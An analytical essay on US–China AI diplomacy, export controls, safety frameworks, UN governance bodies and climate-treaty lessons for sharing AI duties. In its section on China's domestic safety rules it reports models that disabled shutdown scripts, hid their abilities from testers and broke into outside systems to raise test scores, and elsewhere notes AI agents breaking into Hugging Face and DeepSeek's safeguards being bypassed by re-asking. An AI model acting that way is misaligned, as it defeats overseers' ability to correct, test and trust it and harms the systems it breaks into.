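On 9 October 2025 China announced controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chip-making machines. Under the broadest of them, a foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to ship a product from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of its value. A motor factory in Vietnam would have had to ask Beijing's permission to export such a product, though Vietnam had done nothing to China. Applications connected with the most advanced chips, or with AI that had potential military uses, would have faced case-by-case review. China's claim of authority over foreign products closely resembles the American claim over chips made in Taiwan.

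China's defence is that it was retaliating. The trade scholar Cui, in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, points out that China's announcements came ten days after the American rule on companies half owned by listed firms. Both governments suspended these measures in the November truce. A country can retaliate and still sincerely want a world without such controls, just as it can arm itself while hoping for disarmament. But the defence would be more convincing if China's rules had applied only to the United States.

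A year later, on 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The full draft list also covered biomedicine and solar power, and would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26 others. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the official explanation that the revision was routine and not aimed at any particular country.

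The draft covers moving restricted technology abroad or running it on foreign servers, but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so foreigners could keep using Chinese models online. For a developing country, this favours the less secure form of access. A Kenyan hospital can keep a model it has downloaded whatever Beijing decides, but it could lose access to one it uses through a website in Hangzhou.

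In practice, China still allowed its AI to go abroad. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cited an account linked to state television. An opinion column, The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concluded that Beijing was making clear it could stop the outflow, without actually doing so. Chinese scholars have the same fear about American rules, that they could be used later. Tan's *China wants the world to use its AI* (2026) noted reports that Chinese regulators were discussing going further, by limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, in the same month that Xi promised to share AI with the world.

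So China does not consistently follow its own principle. That is evidence against the idea that it regards access to AI as a right, because it would then owe that access even to rivals. It is weaker evidence that the complaint about containment is insincere. People who break a rule often resent it when others do the same to them, and a government that withholds supplies to pressure its rivals has good reason to believe that Washington does too.

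### Safety rules at home

China's refusal to slow down looks less like a pretext because its domestic safety guidance has become steadily more serious. Its standards committee published the first version of its framework in 2024. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, warned about losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also conceded that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Its answer to that problem was to call for stronger assessment, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found unsatisfying.

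Version 3.0 of the framework came out in September 2026. Its preface says that AI has begun to improve itself and raises the question of whether the pace and direction of change will escape human control. The framework describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, and broke into outside systems to improve their test scores. That passage doesn't name OpenAI, as a propagandist would almost certainly have done. The framework also says that nobody can recall or repair every copy of an open model, an awkward admission for a country that promotes them.

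But the framework is only guidance, so officials give up very little by signing it, and it calls promoting innovation the first priority. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* said of version 2.0 that the regulator was using these yearly updates to keep its influence without issuing new binding laws. A revision of China's cybersecurity law added no binding duties for AI developers either, according to *AI Safety in China #23*.

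China's safety institute is similarly limited. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities and laboratories, as its counterpart to the British and American institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credited its creation to several years of work by well-connected experts, including Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and the former diplomat Fu Ying. Their access to the leadership gives the network some influence, but not the power to stop a model.

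Chinese companies have shown less evidence of safety work than their regulators have. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, which found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute found that users could get past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards just by asking again, according to the newsletter *AI Under Heaven—01*.

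Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* has since reported a staged release of one model, GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and steps by Moonshot to limit its Kimi models' skill at cyberattacks. Moonshot's decision comes closest to a costly signal in this part of the record, because the company gave up some capability for safety without an American asking it to. Moonshot says that removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, though, and Moonshot released the weights.

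Political control explains much of the rest. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), from an American think tank that favours competing hard with China, argues that Chinese officials are torn between control and speed, while Americans argue about safety and speed. Chen's list of AI risks starts with political security and hostile forces using fake videos to deepen social divisions. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a promise of *anquan* may refer to controlling a rogue model or to censoring jokes about Xi. Meanwhile, the government wants the use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

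*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) offers a harsher reading, in which Beijing keeps its rules permissive to give its companies an edge while presenting itself abroad as the responsible power. The evidence from 2026 suggests a less cynical explanation, that Chinese officials appear to be worried about frontier AI but not yet enough to impose much of a safety burden on their own companies. The same description arguably fits American officials.

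China's domestic safety policy cannot show whether it believes that calls for AI restraint are a form of containment. Someone convinced that Washington wants to cripple Chinese AI would be reluctant to slow its development, no matter how much they feared the technology. Domestic policy is better evidence of whether China would keep a limit it accepted as fair.

### What researchers know about Chinese opinion

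Researchers cannot survey the Politburo, so they study documents and the people who advise it. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, by Saad Siddiqui, Kristy Loke and colleagues (2025), compares more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages and finds considerable overlap in concern about unreliable and opaque systems. The documents were all written for publication, so the comparison measures what governments and companies are willing to say publicly.

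Experts do not all share the framework's priorities. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in a comprehensive report that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this risk a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. This work predates the break-ins of July 2026, which may have changed the think tank's ranking.

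In May 2026 *China-US launch AI dialogue* collected the published views of named Chinese specialists around Trump's visit to Beijing. One of them, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, called the idea of an AI race deeply problematic and warned that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning system for an attack. These comments suggest that at least some Chinese experts don't see all American safety talk as a trick. But the editors chose whom to include, and specialists who write about dialogue with America probably favor it more than their colleagues do.

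It is unclear how much the leaders listen. That month a speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but thought the leaders had not made up their minds about it. If so, asking whether China's position is sincere may assume a settled position that did not yet exist.

### Brazil and Kenya

Brazil passes the cost test more clearly than China does in its aid to others. The 23 billion reais it plans to invest in AI is a lot to spend just to support a talking point. Lula makes the same attacks on big technology companies to Brazilian voters as to foreign leaders. His government also offered tax breaks in September 2025 to data-centre investors, mostly large foreign companies, though it wanted them to reserve part of their capacity for the Brazilian market. In December 2024, the Senate passed a bill that would restrain AI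 at home by banning some uses and regulating risky ones. None of this shows whether Brazil would accept a limit on frontier models, because it doesn't have any.

Kenya has less money to spend, so its lack of a large AI budget is weak evidence of what its government believes. A test based on spending will always make rich states look more sincere. Kenya gave up little by signing the agreement for China's organisation and texts about frontier safety.

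How a government treats its own workers is better evidence of whether it believes in the right it claims. The 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development gives that right to individuals as well as peoples. Kenyans who had moderated disturbing content for foreign technology companies sued over their working conditions, and in December 2024 President William Ruto said his government had changed the law so that outsourcing firms would not face such lawsuits again. He wanted the jobs, which is also a development aim, but his statement still suggests that Kenya's government cares more about the country's right to an AI industry than about its workers' share in the benefits.

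### Why sincerity does not settle the argument

During the Cold War, Soviet newspapers attacked racial segregation in the United States to embarrass a rival, while their own government held millions of people in camps or internal exile. In 1952 the US Justice Department itself told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination was supplying Communist propaganda. Segregation was still wrong, and the critics' motive had no bearing on whether Black children in Kansas should have to attend separate schools.

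A freeze on AI would preserve the American lead whether or not Guo Jiakun sincerely objects to it, and Kenya would still lack computing power if China lost interest in the issue. Sincerity helps predict what a government will do once it has what it asked for, but it doesn't make a claim true. A Chinese official may be certain, perhaps partly out of wounded national pride, that American fears of losing control of AI are a pretext, and the systems may still be dangerous.

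## What the two frames do to negotiations

Negotiators have to answer a claim whether or not the people making it believe it. In talks on AI, China has complained that American restrictions are containment, and developing countries have claimed a right to the technology. Both frames have affected who meets, what they discuss and what they can sign. Nothing the United States and China agreed to between 2024 and 2026 limits how capable an AI system may become. But the American government also had its own reasons to avoid such a limit, so the frames may explain less of that result than they seem to.

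### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to start them. The Americans said beforehand that their technology controls were not up for negotiation. They wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI, and they complained about China's misuse of it. The Chinese delegation objected to American "restrictions and suppression" in AI and asked for the UN to be the main channel for governing the technology. Both sides called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden.

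The two presidents reached one agreement that year, in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, and China had no known plan to hand the decision to a machine. The agreement did not require either country to give up any chips, models or warheads, or provide a way to verify the other's compliance. Still, China did not withdraw from the agreement when the United States tightened its chip controls about two weeks later.

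### Washington, September 2026

AI returned to the leaders' agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) said the visit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain. By July the two governments were planning talks on frontier AI. Beijing accepted the talks even though Chinese commentators, according to Asia Times, were predicting more curbs on China and saw the talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the race.

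Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the preparatory meeting in New York on 20 September. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage for* (2026) reported that they discussed a channel for AI concerns. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry counted this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Diplomats and security officials had led the Geneva talks, whereas the officials who negotiate tariffs led these.

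Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of what they agreed.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
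| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

The United States calls its AI dialogue with China a "super intelligence" dialogue because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text does not use it. The American name could mislead readers who know the word "superintelligence" from the campaign to ban it. Trump means AI in general, and the dialogue has no special mandate to discuss such a ban.

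Neither government explained which incidents would call for an alert. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test. Beijing might take the intrusion for an attack, and a quick call from Washington could prevent a dangerous response. But the company would have to tell its government promptly, and the government would have to admit the failure to a rival. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

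### Shenzhen, November 2026

In September Bessent suggested the dialogue might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. China's public summary of the September agreement included none of these subjects.

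The Commerce Department released its rule on renting chips abroad six days after that speech and three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. China protested, but the meeting went ahead. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and repeats the phrase from his 2023 Initiative that AI should always remain "under human control".

Bessent announced a more specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention military decisions, so the evidence for this agreement comes from the American side.

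Its scope is also unclear. Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", and the second phrase would leave out a drone choosing a single target. Requiring human involvement is weaker than requiring human control, since an officer who approves a list of targets every ten seconds is involved. Even so, the agreement would go beyond the Lima statement if China confirmed it, because it would cover conventional weapons.

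On the day of their own meeting, Trump and Xi issued a "Declaration toward Peace" with Vladimir Putin. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the three promised talks on nuclear risks but set no timetable. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) does not list AI among the points of agreement, though the declaration would have been an obvious place to bring Russia into the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

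It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November was held as a separate meeting. Neither government had announced a date two days before the summit, and neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a session. The dialogue may have consisted only of what Trump and Xi said about AI in their hour together.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their remaining business there is mostly trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Other governments may have little chance to add AI to the agenda. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had cut back the G20 agenda. Trump also said in 2025 that he would not invite South Africa, whose president later made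 the safety proposal to BRICS.

### The talks at the United Nations

Developing countries have had more influence at the UN. In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, which promised two new bodies for AI, and on 26 August 2025 the General Assembly agreed their terms by consensus. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year the panel summarises the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to every UN member.

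The terms reflect what the Group of 77 had been asking for. No country can have more than two nationals on the panel, and the dialogue's subjects include gaps in countries' capacity and open models, but not a limit on frontier capability. The resolution also limits both bodies to non-military AI and requires the panel's reports to be "non-prescriptive". So the panel could conclude that a certain kind of training run is likely to produce a system nobody can control, but it could not recommend that governments forbid it.

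The United States objected even to this. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel still includes two Americans, two Chinese members and Yoshua Bengio. The dialogue held its first session in Geneva that July and is due to meet in New York in 2027.

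On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Such oversight would go well beyond a panel that isn't allowed to give advice. But Guterres can't make governments negotiate, and his term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to take up the idea or drop it.

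### Linking safety to chips

Issue linkage, which makes agreement on one subject depend on another, can ruin a deal that both sides want. Suppose an incident channel is worth 2 points to each country, but China will sign only if the United States also sells it chips. China would gain 6 points from the sale and the United States would lose 5. The package would leave the United States 3 points worse off, so it refuses, and neither country gets the channel. Linkage can also rescue the deal. If China adds rare-earth magnets, which gain the United States 4 points and lose China 3, the United States gains 1 point overall and China gains 5.

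The Geneva talks resembled the failed package, although China's complaint about chips was not the only reason they stalled. A clearer example came in July 2024, when China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with Washington because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. The 2025 exchange of H20 chips for magnets resembled the successful package, but it included no AI safety measure.

By 2026 Bessent could negotiate over AI risk, tariffs and chips, which should make it easier to trade one for another but also exposes the AI dialogue to every trade dispute. The dialogue has held up well so far. China could easily have used a new chip rule in the week of the summit as an excuse to cancel it, but kept talking. The link to trade may have protected the AI talks this time, because cancelling them would also have put other things at risk for China, including the tariff truce.

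### Choosing items that cost no capability

When two rivals disagree about who should be allowed to advance, they tend to look for subjects that don't raise the question. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group made a version of this argument to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He said that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls, and that both sides might prefer to start with something easy, which could also build trust.

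The same selection happens within AI negotiations. A promise not to automate nuclear launch decisions constrains neither side if neither wanted to automate them, and an incident channel doesn't slow either side down. Keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists restricts third parties, which could eventually include developing countries that rely on open models and had no part in the talks. A compute threshold or a slowdown would affect the race itself, so China would ask whether it preserved the American lead, and Americans would ask whether it gave that lead away.

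Bessent said that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Such agreements can still save lives. They may also make later ones easier, as Chen suggests, but two and a half years after Geneva the subjects have moved only from nuclear weapons to military decisions and accident reports.

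Unofficial talks cover more topics because nobody in them can commit a government. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes a network of think tanks and universities where American and Chinese experts discuss AI's dangers and possible ways forward. The experts still have to persuade officials who are worried about the AI race.

### Audiences at home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. A leader bargains both with a foreign government and with the people at home whose support a deal needs. Putnam called the deals those people would accept the "win-set". Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

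A hypothetical deal would limit frontier AI in the US and China and relax some chip controls, with the relaxation measured from 0 to 10. Xi could defend the deal to his colleagues if the relaxation were at least 3, and Trump could grant up to 4 without serious political damage, so anything from 3 to 4 would work. If a scandal then lowered Trump's maximum to 2, no level would work, even if both presidents still wanted the deal.

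Congress does not have to approve an incident channel, but it can pass laws that stop a president from relaxing chip controls.

What both sides said about restraint in September had also made it harder for their leaders to back down. Trump dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese state media called the American proposals a trick to hold China back. A leader who then accepts a slowdown has to explain why he agreed to something his own side had called a conspiracy or a trick.

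This constraint is probably weaker in China, where the government controls the newspapers that spread the accusation. ChinaTechNews noted that the rhetoric cooled within weeks. Xi still has to satisfy ministries, companies and the security service, but he doesn't face an opposition party that can quote the Global Times against him. Putnam also pointed out that a negotiator gains from seeming constrained by domestic politics, so both governments have a reason to exaggerate how angry their publics would be.

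### China's promises to its partners

A private bargain with Washington would be hard to reconcile with China's promises to developing countries about equal rights and the UN. On 28 September, two days after the governments published their agreement, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone. He added that China wanted a central role for the UN.

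If the two leading powers agreed on a ceiling, China would have to tell the members of its new AI organisation that it had negotiated away models they might have used. Some would object, and others might ask what they would get in return. This gives China a reason to prefer a limit adopted at the UN, where its partners would have a vote and share responsibility for the result. A UN limit would also take longer to agree, because China would need the consent of governments still asking for their first data centres.

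These promises probably constrain how China negotiates more than what it will accept. Beijing entered the bilateral dialogue without its partners, and in October it proposed export controls on its own AI technology. A government willing to restrict AI exports to a partner like Kenya would probably accept a limit on frontier models if it thought the limit served China.

### Whether the United States would have agreed anyway

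The record of 2026 can also be explained without either frame. Trump did not want a limit on AI. In September he said that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the summit in Shenzhen he told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would stifle the technology, and would not allow it. (His exact words are in some doubt. Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has him opposing "globalist" regulation, which would mean that he was rejecting international rules in particular.)

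If China had dropped every complaint about containment in September, Trump would still have been reluctant to add guardrails, and the summit would probably have produced the same dialogue and channel. American unwillingness therefore limited negotiations in 2026 more than China's complaints did. The UN vote supports this conclusion, since Washington opposed a panel that has no power over chips or models.

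The explanation works less well for 2024. Biden's government had signed the Bletchley Declaration, set up a safety institute and asked for talks on AI risk, yet it achieved only the nuclear statement. The US would not discuss its chip controls, which China insisted on including. But Biden did not offer a mutual limit on capability either, so nobody knows whether China would have refused one.

American unwillingness is also tied to the rivalry. Trump objects that guardrails could make the United States lose its lead, much as China objects that they could make that lead permanent. If chip controls and accusations of containment have made each government more afraid of falling behind, they have contributed to both refusals.

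China might also refuse a limit for reasons of its own. At the leaders' session where Trump attacked regulation, Xi called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged the region to use more of both, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Two weeks later in Hong Kong, Gao Wen rejected a general slowdown without mentioning American motives. An American president who offered to lift the chip controls in exchange for a common limit would remove China's best-documented grievance, but would still have to persuade people like Gao that slower progress was worthwhile.

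## What climate agreements show about unequal duties

Climate negotiators have faced a similar refusal for more than thirty years. China and India objected from the start to limits on coal and oil, which could hold back countries that industrialised late. Governments responded by giving rich countries heavier duties than poor ones. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two networks of campaign groups from developing countries asked the UN's new dialogue on AI governance to adopt the same principle.

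### The principle of 1992

In Article 3 of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC), governments agreed to protect the climate in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". This means that every country has some duty, even a poor one such as Malawi, but the duties can vary. Developed countries were to take the lead.

There are two reasons for asking more of rich countries. The first is that they did more to cause the problem. The preamble to the UNFCCC records that they had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, and old emissions matter because some of the carbon dioxide from a Victorian cotton mill is still in the air. The second is that rich countries have more money and technology to deal with the problem. In 1992 both reasons applied to roughly the same countries, but they can conflict. Ukraine,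 for example, had burned coal for a century but was nearly bankrupt, while Singapore was rich but had emitted little.

The United States accepted only the argument about means. At the Rio summit that June, its delegation said rich countries had a special role because of their wealth and expertise, but rejected any liability for the past.

### From Kyoto to Paris

The UNFCCC listed by name the rich countries of the time, along with Russia and much of eastern Europe, and treated all other countries as developing. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 then set binding emission limits for the listed countries only.

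The U.S. Senate had rejected this approach five months earlier. In the Byrd–Hagel resolution, it voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign any agreement limiting rich countries' emissions unless developing countries accepted scheduled limits in the same period. It counted 129 countries as developing, including China, India, Mexico and South Korea. Mexico and South Korea had by then joined the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that negotiators had used to draw up the list, but their duties under the climate convention hadn't changed. President Clinton's government signed Kyoto anyway and never asked the Senate to approve it. George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

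The list soon became outdated. The shares below are rounded from the Global Carbon Project's estimates and leave out deforestation.

| Country | Share of world CO2 emissions, 1990 | Share in 2023 | Share of all emissions up to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | 13% | 24% |
| China | 11% | 32% | 15% |
| India | 3% | 8% | 3% |

China became the largest emitter in about 2006, the year after the Kyoto Protocol took effect, but the protocol didn't limit its emissions. Canada withdrew in 2011, complaining that the protocol covered neither the United States nor China. China could reply that the United States had emitted far more in total. Both arguments fit the principle, which doesn't specify how much weight to give past emissions.

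In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments dropped binding limits for listed countries and let each country set its own contribution. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, credit India with much of the remaining difference between the duties of developed and developing countries. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, argued in Paris that rich countries had the most room to cut emissions and that poorer ones needed space to grow. Under Article 4, developed countries "should" lead by setting targets for cuts across their whole economies, while the agreement only encourages developing countries to move towards such targets.

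A late draft of the Paris Agreement said "shall" where the final text says "should". American negotiators insisted on the change. "Shall" would have created a legal duty for rich countries alone, which the Senate had voted against in the Byrd-Hagel resolution. Susan Biniaz, a former climate lawyer at the State Department, points out in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* that the resolution was not limited to the Kyoto Protocol.

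Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, but members face no penalty for missing their targets or leaving. The United States has left twice, most recently on 27 January 2026, according to the notes to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*. An AI treaty on this model would be easy to sign, but each government could set a limit that its own companies had no plans to exceed.

### Why the ozone agreement worked better

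The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer from chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. It also treats poor countries differently, but every member must eventually phase out the same chemicals. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person per year could delay its cuts by ten years. Rich countries gave up most uses of these chemicals by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010.

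In 1990 governments added a fund to the Montreal Protocol to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. If a refrigerator factory in India needed new equipment to use a safer chemical, the fund could pay for the conversion, but not for the factory itself. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after they secured the fund. Rich countries have since paid more than $4 billion into it.

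Under the Montreal Protocol, a developing country could lose its delay if its consumption rose above the limit in the early years, whereas under the UNFCCC a country kept its place on the list however much it emitted. The Montreal delay also had an end date, so an American senator could tell a chemical company in Delaware that its Indian competitors would face the same ban later. Kyoto set no date by which China had to accept an emissions limit.

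The problem was also easier to solve. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and they could profit from developing substitutes. The largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. The blog post *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) explains that members also made staying out expensive by restricting trade in the chemicals with non-members. Members review the controls at least every four years, after expert panels report on the science, technology and economics, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*.

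Frontier AI meets the condition of having few producers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield argues that international rules can focus on five to ten companies, and that only one to three companies carry out many steps in the supply chain.

The condition about substitutes is harder to meet. A hospital can schedule appointments with a small model instead of a frontier one, much as a refrigerator can run on a different gas. But a government that wants the strongest AI for its army has no safer substitute, because it wants an advantage over other governments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also attributes the ozone agreement's success to a clear scientific consensus about the danger, and argues that AI, by comparison, develops faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate consequences for competition.

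Trade measures could be powerful, since everyone needs chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would deny non-members access to AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence. Unlike American chip controls, this restriction would end for any country that joined. But every member would accept the same ban on developing superintelligence, with no delay for countries that are behind. China might see the treaty as a choice between giving up the race and losing access to chips, and it would want to know who decides which chips are covered.

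Violations of an AI agreement would also have to be detected differently. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that emissions of one banned ozone-destroying chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China cracked down and emissions fell. Air samples cannot reveal an illegal training run, so inspectors would need other evidence, such as records of chip use.

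### Who is responsible for a harm that has not happened?

Climate negotiators could count emissions that were already in the air, but AI has not yet caused a global catastrophe, so nobody can divide the blame for one. American companies did more than anyone else to start the race, and an American company's agents broke into Hugging Face. That gives the United States a duty to prevent more break-ins, but it doesn't mean the United States owes Kenya more for every model trained since 2012.

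The campaign groups that wrote to the UN are concerned about present harms. They argue that the AI industry relies on poorly paid labour, minerals, land, energy and water from the South, and that communities there have little say in it and receive little of the benefit. They want rich countries to support locally led AI infrastructure, and they want a moratorium on systems that threaten human rights, such as spyware and autonomous weapons. These arguments support compensation and better working conditions, but they don't establish who should stop training frontier models.

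CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, which summarizes the groups' statement, quotes them as saying that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations dominate global AI systems". On their account, China would be among those that owe something rather than a fellow victim.

If being responsible for a future harm means creating the risk of it now, the developers of the most dangerous systems are responsible. They also know most about how to test and restrain those systems. Both reasons behind the climate principle therefore apply to much the same companies, and a duty that starts at a high level of capability would cover them without listing countries. The same rule would bind Malawi but require nothing of it while no one there is building such systems.

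### What would count as capability

*Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) uses the climate principle as a major example of tying a state's legal duties to its abilities. For AI, China's position would depend on which measure of ability is used.

| Measure | China's position | Problem with the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | About a sixth of the American level in 2024 | Portugal would owe more than China |
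| Private investment in AI | About a twelfth of the American total in 2024 | It misses government money |
| AI computing power | A distant second to the United States | A country may only host machines that foreigners control |
| Best models | Months behind the United States | It can miss a country that is buying chips quickly |

The investment ratio comes from the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. It proposes sharing duties according to each country's level of development, technological capacity and ability to govern AI, and making "technologically leading developers" responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models. China could claim lighter duties because of its income, but Alibaba and Moonshot are leading developers by any reasonable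 definition. The proposal does not settle whether a country's income or its developers' technological lead should take priority.

American politicians would probably not accept income as the measure. When the Senate approved an amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2022, it attached a declaration that China is not a developing country. China still insists that it is, though its premier, Li Qiang, said in September 2025 that it would not seek new special treatment in World Trade Organization talks. An AI agreement could similarly let China keep the label while its companies accept the duties of the leaders.

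The 2016 amendment that the senators were voting on also shows that developing countries need not all get the same terms. It limits a group of gases that warm the climate. China had to freeze its use of them in 2024, while India has until 2028.

### What an exemption would cost

The least developed countries produced about 1.1 percent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry in 2019, according to figures that Abungu and colleagues cite. Exempting them all from a climate agreement would leave that 1.1 percent uncontrolled. But exempting an AI developer may do more damage than the developer's share of the industry suggests.

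Suppose three developers could each build a system that nobody knows how to control, and each system would have the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe. A treaty stops two of the developers and exempts the third.

| Chance that one system causes a catastrophe | Risk if all three build | Risk if only the exempt developer builds | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.9% | 2% | 66% |
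| 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 43% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 90% | 10% |

Stopping two of three equal polluters always removes two-thirds of their emissions, but stopping two of three AI developers removes about two-thirds of the risk only if each system is fairly safe. Someone who expects such a system to be disastrous therefore has the strongest reason to refuse any exemption near the frontier, while someone who thinks the danger is small can allow exemptions more freely. The table also leaves out the possibility that the other two developers might not keep to the limit while a rival exceeded it.

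In a 2023 essay that Abungu and colleagues quote, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman argue that AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology" and must have no gaps anywhere. The World Internet Conference similarly warns that a gap in one country's rules could become a risk to the whole world, although it also favours differentiated duties. Strict governance everywhere is compatible with differentiated duties if poor countries get help and lighter paperwork but no developer anywhere may exceed the limit on dangerous systems.

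Giving China a ten-year delay, like the one the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries, would therefore be a mistake, because Chinese developers could pass the American frontier within months if American companies stopped. Even without a delay, a common ceiling would give China time to catch up.

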